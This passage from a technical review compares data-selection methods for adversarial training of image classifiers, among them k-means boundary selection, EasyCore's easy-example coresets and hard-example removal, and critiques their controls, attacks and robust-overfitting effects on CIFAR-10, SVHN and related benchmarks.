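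In the example, suppose the two distributions are round and equally common, each with a standard deviation of 1. C then has probabilities of 88% and 12%, a gap of 0.76. B and D both have a gap of 0.9999, because the probabilities depend on the difference between the squared distances, which is 20 for both. This version therefore doesn't favour the outlier. A fitted mixture could behave differently, since its distributions can have different shapes.

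The simplest alternative uses no clustering and keeps the images for which the intermediate model's highest class probability is lowest. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this can pick noisy outliers and that networks are often overconfident. The objection about outliers also partly applies to their own k-means method, as image D shows.

Both rivals add the same random share, so all three methods can be tuned through β. Purely random selection has no such setting.

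### Results against random selection

Ghosh and colleagues trained the final Wide ResNets with TRADES. The perturbation budget was 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.015 for SVHN. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

| Pool | Share kept | Random | Confidence | Gaussian mixture | K-means | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 1% | 49.8 | 51.5 | 52.1 | 52.9 | 58.6 |
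| same | 10% | 52.4 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| same | 20% | 54.2 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| CIFAR-10, generated | 1% | 49.6 | 50.7 | 51.8 | 52.5 | 58.4 |
| same | 10% | 52.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| same | 20% | 54.2 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 57.2 | 58.4 |
| SVHN, photographs | 1% | 70.3 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 75.3 |
| same | 10% | 73.0 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 75.2 | 75.3 |
| same | 20% | 73.2 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 75.1 | 75.3 |
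| SVHN, generated | 1% | 70.5 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 75.2 |
| same | 10% | 72.4 | 73.5 | 74.1 | 74.8 | 75.2 |
| same | 20% | 74.0 | 74.5 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 75.2 |

K-means beat random selection in all 12 rows, by 2.9 to 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.6 on SVHN. In all four pools, training on 10% of the images, chosen with k-means, did better than training on a random 20%. The random subsets are a proper control because they matched the k-means subsets in size, network and attack, and on CIFAR-10 also in training length (100 epochs).

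The results have no error bars. If individual runs had the standard deviation of 0.54 points from *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.76 points. The smallest CIFAR-10 lead would be almost four times that.

Tuning β could explain a small part of the lead. If Ghosh and colleagues tried five values and reported the best, noise alone would add about 0.6 points. They also picked the best checkpoint by robust accuracy, apparently on the test images, though they did this for every method. Selecting by confidence has the same β setting, and k-means still beat it by 1.4 to 3.3 points on CIFAR-10.

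On SVHN, the method's advantage looks larger under PGD than under AutoAttack. With 10% of the extra images, k-means beat random selection by 4.3 points under PGD but only 2.2 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, its leads under the two attacks were much closer to each other.

The advantage of k-means over random selection was also smaller on a ResNet-18. With 20% of the extra photographs, k-means scored 54.0% and random selection 53.1%, presumably under PGD, while the whole pool gave 54.7%. On the Wide ResNet, k-means led by 3.2 points under PGD with the same share of the same pool. A small network may be less able to make use of the harder images, but the 0.9-point gap comes from single runs and could be mostly noise.

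### Chest X-rays

Ghosh and colleagues also tried k-means selection for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They had 852 labelled images, half of them from infected patients, and added images from a separate collection of 5,910. With 10% of the extra images, robust accuracy under PGD was 56% for k-means and 53% for random selection. With 20%, k-means reached 57%, and using all the extra images gave 58%.

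These differences are too small to mean much. The test set was a fifth of the labelled images, or about 170, so a lead of three points is about five images. The standard error of a single accuracy near 56% is 3.8 points. If the test set has equal numbers of infected and uninfected patients, a network that always gives the same answer scores 50% under any attack, and none of these networks scored much higher than that under attack.

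### Five to ten times less data

The abstract claims "nearly identical robust accuracies" with five to ten times less unlabelled data. This is fair on SVHN, where k-means with a tenth of the pool came within 0.4 points of the result from the full pool, for both photographs and generated images.

On CIFAR-10, the claim holds only for the lower figure. With a fifth of the pool, k-means selection was 0.8 points behind the whole pool for photographs and 1.2 points behind for generated images. With a tenth, the gaps were 3.3 and 2.6 points. Selecting a tenth of the photographs kept about two-thirds of the robustness that the whole pool added.

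"Less data" also refers only to the final adversarial training. Someone still has to collect or generate the full pool, and the intermediate model has to process all of it before the selection. The smaller subset does reduce the storage needed for the final stage, which is the longest.

### Training on the whole pool for as long

The more serious problem is that the time saving came from halving the number of epochs. With k-means selection, training on CIFAR-10 with photographs took 14.78 hours, about half of the 28.50 hours for the whole pool. Ghosh and colleagues trained for 100 epochs instead of 200, and they define an epoch as 50,000 images whatever the size of the dataset, so discarding images doesn't shorten an epoch.

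The obvious control is therefore to train on the whole pool for 100 epochs. Ghosh and colleagues report this comparison, and the next table shows it alongside the main CIFAR-10 results. Accuracies are in percent. The times for the whole pool at 100 epochs are estimates based on the time per epoch, and no time includes generating the images.

| Pool | Images used | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack | Hours |
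|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Whole pool | 200 | 89.7 | 58.6 | 28.50 |
| same | Whole pool | 100 | 88.0 | 57.6 | about 14.25 |
| same | K-means, 20% | 100 | 88.7 | 57.8 | 14.78 |
| same | Random, 20% | 100 | 87.1 | 54.2 | 14.25 |
| Generated | Whole pool | 400 | 85.7 | 58.4 | 57.13 |
| same | Whole pool | 100 | 83.0 | 55.9 | about 14.25 |
| same | K-means, 20% | 100 | 85.5 | 57.2 | 15.27 |
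| same | Random, 20% | 100 | 85.4 | 54.2 | 14.25 |

With photographs, k-means beat the whole pool by only 0.2 points under AutoAttack, or 20 test images, and took slightly longer because of the selection. Almost all the time saving was possible without selecting images. With generated images, k-means led by 1.3 points, and its clean accuracy was 2.5 points higher. Clustering may have made training more efficient in that case, although the 1.3-point lead is less than two standard deviations by the earlier estimate.

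In the main text, Ghosh and colleagues discuss the generated images and conclude that the gain comes partly from better samples, but they don't discuss the near-tie for photographs. Their table also includes results with a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve. With that schedule and photographs, training on the whole pool for 100 epochs gave only 50.4%. That test is unfair if the curve was set for the full 200 epochs, because the learning rate would still have been high when training stopped.

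The random subset probably did so much worse than the whole pool because its images were repeated more often, which gave the network more chance to overfit them. If half of each batch comes from the extra images, 100 epochs include 2.5 million draws from them. Each image then appears 25 times in training with a fixed subset of 100,000, but only five times with the pool of 500,000.

K-means clearly beat a fixed random subset, but with photographs it only tied with training on the whole pool, which is almost the same as drawing a new random subset every epoch. The method is most useful when storage is too limited to keep the whole pool available during training.

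### Is closeness to the boundary the reason?

Ghosh and colleagues argue that k-means works because it finds images near the decision boundary, where small perturbations can change the prediction. This is plausible, but they measure closeness to the boundary only indirectly. The surface halfway between two cluster centres is the network's decision boundary only if the clusters match the classes and the last layer's weights separate the classes at that surface.

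A direct measure exists. The last layer is linear, so the distance from an image's features z to the surface where classes i and j have equal scores is

$$\frac{\big|(w_i-w_j)\cdot z+b_i-b_j\big|}{\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert}$$

where w and b are that layer's weights and constants. Ranking images by this distance to the nearest competing class would need no clustering. If closeness to the boundary is what helps, it should do at least as well as k-means. The three strategies in the paper don't include it.

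Ghosh and colleagues also tried clustering features from CLIP, a network trained on images and text from the internet but not specifically on CIFAR-10's ten classes. Clean and robust accuracy were similar to those with the intermediate model's features. The boundary of one particular network therefore seems less important than the argument implies, although images that are ambiguous in one good feature space may also be ambiguous in another.

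They also noticed that in a two-dimensional plot, the images chosen with k-means lay along straighter lines than those chosen with the Gaussian mixture. They suggest this matches the network's boundaries, which are flat in the last layer. But points at equal distances from two centres lie on a flat surface by definition, so k-means would produce this pattern even if the surface were in the wrong place. The plot also used t-SNE, which can bend and stretch the space.

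Wrong labels don't seem to hurt training much, even though the intermediate model is most likely to mislabel the images between clusters. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on SVHN, whose extra images come with true labels. With 10% of the images, k-means selection scored 86.3% under PGD with either the model's labels or the true ones, while random selection rose from 82.0% to 82.7% with the true labels. The same test isn't possible on CIFAR-10, whose extra images have no true labels.

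Another possible reason is that the pools contain too many easy images. Earlier researchers assembled the photographs for CIFAR-10 by using a classifier's scores to choose 50,000 images for each class, which probably favoured clear examples. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) cites evidence that diffusion-generated images are easier to classify than real ones. Adding images from between the clusters could correct this imbalance. This explanation would also help reconcile the result with Kaufmann and colleagues' finding that removing low-loss images was especially harmful. They removed easy images from the original training set, whereas Ghosh and colleagues kept that whole set and chose only what to add.

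The experiments with β fit this explanation but don't prove it. For 20% of the generated CIFAR-10 images, the best result came from choosing 40% of the subset near the halfway surfaces and the rest at random. For 10% of the SVHN photographs, the best share near the surfaces was 60%. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the decline at higher values of β to overfitting near the boundary. They recommend a smaller β when adding more images, but these two examples also differ in dataset and type of image, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

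### Generating only the images needed

Selecting from a million generated images means generating all of them first, which took 3.9 hours. Ghosh and colleagues therefore changed the diffusion model so that it would produce images between clusters directly. They clustered the labelled images' features and then trained the model a little further with the objective

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{diffusion}}+\lambda\,(d_2-d_1)$$

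The first term keeps the images realistic, and the second penalises those that are much closer to one centre than to any other. For simplicity, the formula leaves out the averaging over images and noise. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. About 10 to 20 epochs of this extra training were enough, and image quality and variety declined with many more.

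They mixed these images with ones from the original diffusion model, in the same proportions as before. With 200,000 images in total, AutoAttack accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 57.2% when the same number were selected from a million. Total time fell from 19.1 to 15.7 hours. A random subset of 200,000 ordinary generated images, which is a suitable control, scored 54.2%. The guided images also beat random ones by about three points at the two smaller sizes. Because this version doesn't require the full pool, it is easier to justify than selection when the pool doesn't already exist.

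### Other recent uses of clustering

No other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine clustering-based selection, adversarial training and a random-subset control. Recent work on efficient adversarial training mostly scores images one at a time. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attacks only the 20–30% of each batch whose predictions are least stable under small changes, and *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) selects images using the decision boundary and training gradients.

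*Cluster-Guided Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Contrastive Learning* uses clusters of unlabelled images to guide the attack itself, choosing better perturbations for contrastive learning without discarding any images. Its supplement, *Cluster Guided Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), picks the number of clusters with a standard measure of how well separated they are. For CIFAR-10, this gave between 60 and 90 clusters, depending on the random seed. So one cluster for each of the ten classes is not an obvious choice, even when the classes are known.

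The nearest equivalent to k-means selection for language models uses the opposite rule. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) clusters a model's internal representations of its training examples and picks one example from each cluster, to cover the data as widely as possible. It compares this method with random selection over repeated runs. However, it tests ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), with no attacks.

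*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) comes closer to robustness by adding safety examples during fine-tuning so that a language model keeps refusing harmful requests. One of its sampling methods, which draws examples from different categories, lowered the attack success rate to 7.79% with 500 examples, compared with 8.70% for random sampling. The standard deviations between runs were 0.93 and 0.91 points, about as large as the difference between the two methods.

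*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger gain. It does train on adversarial outputs, though it selects them for diversity and not explicitly by clustering. Training on harmful responses drawn independently from the model reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 36%, and training on a more diverse set instead reduced it to 24%. The researchers attribute the difference to covering more kinds of failure. But a third sampling method, DBS, did worse than independent sampling, at 41%.

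## Keeping only the easy examples

K-means selection favours images between clusters, where a network's class predictions are uncertain. EasyCore, which Ramesh and colleagues proposed in October 2025, does nearly the opposite, keeping only the images that a network learns most easily. When training and testing used the same perturbation budget, its subsets beat random subsets of the same size in 10 of 11 comparisons. These tests used only PGD, but in older experiments under AutoAttack, dropping hard images also worked better than dropping random ones.

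### The average input gradient norm

EasyCore scores each image by how sensitive the loss is to changes in its pixels, averaged over an ordinary training run. The score is the average input gradient norm (AIGN):

$$\mathrm{AIGN}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta_i,x,y)\big\rVert_2$$

N is the number of epochs and θᵢ the network's parameters at epoch i. The gradient is the one whose signs FGSM uses.

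A linear classifier shows why a low score marks an easily learned image. Each wrong class contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability, so if the classifier's probability that a handwritten 3 is an 8 falls from 9% to 0.9%, the 8's contribution becomes a tenth as long. The gradient therefore shrinks as the classifier becomes confident in the correct label, and a low average means that the classifier became confident early and stayed confident. The gradient is long when the classifier is confidently wrong, so mislabelled images should score even higher than images near the decision boundary.

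Easy images also tend to be typical of their class. Ramesh and colleagues plotted the latent features of CIFAR-10 images in two dimensions. The 10,000 images with the lowest scores lay around the class centres, while the 10,000 with the highest scores lay at the edges and mixed with other classes.

The method has four steps:

1. Train a network normally on the full dataset, saving a copy after every epoch.
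2. Compute each image's gradient norm with every saved copy, and average the results.
3. Keep the images with the lowest averages.
4. Train a new network on those images only.

Scoring the images takes a lot of computation if the scores are used for only one training run. If the first network trains for 300 epochs, the paper's setting for ordinary training on CIFAR-10, steps 1 and 2 take about 600 passes per image. Adversarial training for 100 epochs takes about 1,100 passes on the full data and 660 on 60% of it. With scoring included, EasyCore would take about 1,260, which is more than training on the full data. Ramesh and colleagues argue that the ranking depends on the dataset and hardly on the network, so the scores from one run could be reused for many later training runs.

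### How hard examples could harm easy ones

Ramesh and colleagues argue that a network has to bend its decision boundary to fit hard images, which brings the boundary closer to easy ones. Adversarial training makes this worse because the network must also correctly classify every small perturbation of each image.

Suppose images lie on a line, with an atypical cat at −3 and a typical dog at −5. With a budget of 0.5, the network can label everything from −3.5 to −2.5 as cat and everything from −5.5 to −4.5 as dog. With a budget of 2, it would have to label everything from −5 to −1 as cat and everything from −7 to −3 as dog. These ranges overlap, so the network can't be robust on both images, and removing the atypical cat would remove the conflict.

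Ramesh and colleagues demonstrated the bending with 1,200 points in two dimensions, which form six clusters in two classes. They trained a network with 1.3 million parameters, more than enough to fit every point. Its boundary was complicated around the hard points when it was trained on all 1,200, and smoother when it was trained on only the easiest 720.

The demonstration depends partly on how the data was built. Four small clusters lie in a row, alternating between the classes, and they overlap, so that about one point in ten lies past the halfway line to a given neighbouring cluster. Fitting those points requires a contorted boundary. The other two clusters contain 800 points, so the easiest 720 could come mostly from them. If so, the smoother boundary might not separate some of the small clusters.

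Evidence from real images is more convincing. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without atypical images, which they defined as those that a network gets right only if it has trained on them. Without these images, the network correctly classified 52% of typical test images under PGD. Including all of them lowered that figure to 44% and clean accuracy from 92% to 85%. The atypical images made up about 40% of the training set, so the network did worse with far more data. They also did little to make the network robust on atypical test images, where robust accuracy stayed near 10% throughout training.

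Xu and colleagues suggest the harmful images are those that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. They found no such harm in ordinary training. However, their test set of typical images favours leaving atypical images out of training, because it excludes the test images that atypical training images help the model classify.

### EasyCore against random subsets

The main experiments trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested it with 20-step PGD at the same budget. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. It includes two versions of the adversarial coresets of Dolatabadi and colleagues, which use CRAIG to match the training gradient. One version selects a subset once, and the other selects a new one every 20 epochs.

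| Dataset | Share kept | Random | EasyCore | CRAIG, once | CRAIG, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 23.83 | 28.41 | 26.18 | 30.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 36.27 | 38.71 | 36.05 | 40.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 42.46 | 44.50 | 41.58 | 44.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 46.27 | 48.01 | 44.27 | 45.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 7.04 | 11.94 | 5.54 | 7.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 14.05 | 19.90 | 10.27 | 12.66 |
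| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 19.15 | 23.52 | 13.45 | 15.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 22.40 | 25.53 | 15.52 | 17.51 |

EasyCore beat random selection in every row, by 1.7 to 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.1 to 5.9 on CIFAR-100. The standard deviations were below half a point, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Clean accuracy was also higher in seven of the eight rows.

The result was less consistent on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where Ramesh and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 4/255. EasyCore led by 3.2 points with 5% of the data and by 1.9 points with 20%. With 40%, it scored 51.66%, below the 52.76% for random selection. These results have no error bars, so the deficit at 40% may be noise.

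The coresets did surprisingly badly. Selecting once with CRAIG did worse than random selection in seven of the eight rows, and selecting repeatedly did worse in four. Ramesh and colleagues turned off the warm start, the initial training on the full data, because EasyCore doesn't have one. This makes the comparison more even but removes part of the original method. Li and colleagues trained on gradient-matched subsets of 30% of the data and reached about 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a longer PGD attack. EasyCore needed 60% of the data to exceed that figure, though the two studies' training set-ups differ.

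The tables have no full-data row for adversarial training, so they don't show how much training on the smaller subsets reduces robustness. For comparison, Li and colleagues' full-data TRADES network scored 51.83% under 50-step PGD, about four points above EasyCore's best CIFAR-10 result. Ramesh and colleagues also didn't use AutoAttack.

They also tested EasyCore with ordinary training at a budget of 8/2550, which is a tenth of the usual 8/255 and less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image. With 60% of CIFAR-100, EasyCore scored 31.88%, compared with 24.45% for random selection. With 20% of CIFAR-10, it scored lower than random selection. Even the wins are weak evidence of robustness at 8/255, where networks without adversarial training have almost none.

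### Hard examples and robust overfitting

The idea that hard images harm adversarial training is older than EasyCore and comes from research on overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that if adversarial training continues for too long, robust accuracy falls on test images even as the network improves on its training images. They called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Stopping at the peak made plain PGD training as robust as the published TRADES result.

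Robust overfitting complicates any comparison of subsets. If Ramesh and colleagues tested their networks at the end of training, some of EasyCore's lead could come from overfitting less, and early stopping might shrink that lead.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, avoided this problem by using the best checkpoint of each run. They scored each image by the share of epochs in which the network classified it correctly under attack, then removed either the lowest-scoring images or the same number of random ones. With PGD training, removing the lowest-scoring 40% of CIFAR-10 or 60% of CIFAR-100 reduced robustness under AutoAttack by less than one point. Removing random images lowered robustness quickly. This is better evidence for keeping easy images than the EasyCore results because it combines a random-subset control with a strong attack.

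Robust overfitting also disappeared once Dong and colleagues removed about 30% of CIFAR-10 for PGD training or 50% for TRADES. But clean accuracy fell, and they presented the removal as a way to study the data, not as a method to adopt.

Kaufmann and colleagues found that removing high-loss images gave slightly worse results than removing random ones, perhaps because they measured the loss early in training, before it was clear which images would stay hard. Dong and colleagues averaged their measurements over the whole training run, as AIGN does.

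In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), Liu, Huang and colleagues trained networks on the 10,000 easiest, hardest or randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, with equal class sizes. Training on the easiest images caused no robust overfitting, training on random images did, and training on the hardest images failed. They also estimated an upper limit on how sharply each network's output can change with its input. At 8/255, this limit was about 39 times as high for the network trained on the hardest images as for the one trained on the easiest, which fits the argument about bent boundaries.

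The most recent results are from Lee, Lee and colleagues' *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026). They removed 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and tested a Wide ResNet with Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong attack with the same purpose as AutoAttack. Accuracies are in percent.

| Training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
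| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Training without the hardest fifth therefore gave higher robustness than training on the full dataset, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing more than a fifth made robustness decline again. The gain also shrank at smaller perturbation budgets, as expected from the example of the cat and the dog. At 2/255, removing the hardest 10% slightly reduced robust accuracy.

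The procedure wouldn't save much time, because in the main experiments the network trained on all the images for the first 90 of the 110 epochs and on the smaller set for only the last 20.

### Disagreement about low-loss images

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Robust overfitting disappeared when they removed attacked images with a low loss, but it remained when they removed high-loss ones shortly before overfitting would normally start.

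Part of the disagreement may be about timing. Yu and colleagues found that the overfitting came mainly from images whose loss became low only after the learning rate fell. These may be hard images that the network had just memorised. Lee and colleagues found that a network could correctly classify up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest images under attack if it had trained on them, but 0% if it hadn't. Such images have a low loss by the end of training but a high average loss over the whole run.

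*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports a similar shift. After the learning rate fell, the share of training images with a loss below 0.5 grew to more than 40%.

This doesn't explain why removing high-loss images failed to help. The loss at one point in training may identify hard images less reliably than an average does, or Yu and colleagues may have removed too few.

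### Does PGD hide the benefit?

The lack of AutoAttack results for EasyCore is less worrying than it would be for a method that emphasises images near the decision boundary, such as GAIRAT, whose PGD accuracy greatly overstated its robustness. Dong and colleagues found that removing hard images narrowed the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy, while removing random images left it largely unchanged.

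Lee and colleagues' results show the same pattern. Removing the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy under PGD from 56.44% to 56.18% but raised it under Adaptive Auto Attack from 51.80% to 52.56%. A test with PGD alone would not have shown the gain. EasyCore's lead over random selection could therefore be larger under AutoAttack, but this would need to be tested.

### Reconciling easy and boundary selection

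EasyCore discards many of the images that Ghosh and colleagues look for, yet both methods beat random selection. No study appears to have compared the two methods on the same images, so any explanation for this rests on indirect evidence.

The most obvious difference is the rest of the training data. Ghosh and colleagues kept the full labelled set and added images to it. In their best mix with generated images, images from between clusters made up about a third of the combined set. EasyCore's 20% subset of CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 images. Boundary images may help a network that already trains on many typical ones.

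But harder images aren't always more useful as extra data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a robust CIFAR-10 network with additional images for five epochs and reached 55.49% accuracy under AutoAttack. Giving hard images less weight and adding a penalty like the one in TRADES raised this to 56.99%. The experiment doesn't separate the two changes, so the penalty may account for much of the gain.

Subset size could matter for a similar reason. A small subset of hard images may contain too few examples of each kind for the network to learn anything robust from them. As the subset grows, each additional typical image adds less. EasyCore's shrinking lead on ImageNet-100 fits this explanation, as does Lee and colleagues' finding that removing more than a fifth of CIFAR-10 lowers robustness again. Liu and colleagues added progressively harder images to an easy subset and found that the extra data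 helped only with early stopping.

Labels are another possible explanation. EasyCore uses the dataset's own labels, so a plate that looks like an apple is still labeled a plate. Ghosh and colleagues label extra images with a network's predictions, so the plate would probably be labeled an apple, which would remove the conflict. But on SVHN their method did equally well with true labels, so labels can't be the whole explanation.

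Dong and colleagues inspected the hard images in their study and found that many were ambiguous rather than mislabelled. When Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images random labels, robust accuracy at the end of training fell only from 46.07% to 45.67%, so the correct labels had contributed little to robustness. Removing the images raised robust accuracy to 48.81%.

Softening the labels of hard images may work better than removing those images. Lee and colleagues lowered the target probability of the correct class in proportion to how hard the image was. This gave 54.03% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.56% after removing the hardest 10% of images, and clean accuracy was almost the same as with plain PGD training (87.13% against 87.19%). Softening all labels equally, by the same average amount, gave 51.99% robust accuracy.

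Network size may matter too, since k-means selection had a larger lead on a Wide ResNet than on a ResNet-18, the network used in EasyCore's CIFAR experiments. Ramesh and colleagues found that adversarial training makes a network use more of its capacity. It took 143 directions to capture 95% of the variation in the network's latent features after adversarial training, compared with 12 after ordinary training.

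A larger network doesn't by itself make hard images harmless, though. Lee and colleagues found that hard images did harm in a Wide ResNet, and Rice and colleagues found that changing the network's size didn't prevent robust overfitting. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that sufficiently large networks can fit their adversarial training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data, if the data's quality, the separation of the classes and the size of the perturbations meet certain conditions. The proof constructs such networks, but ordinary training may not find them.
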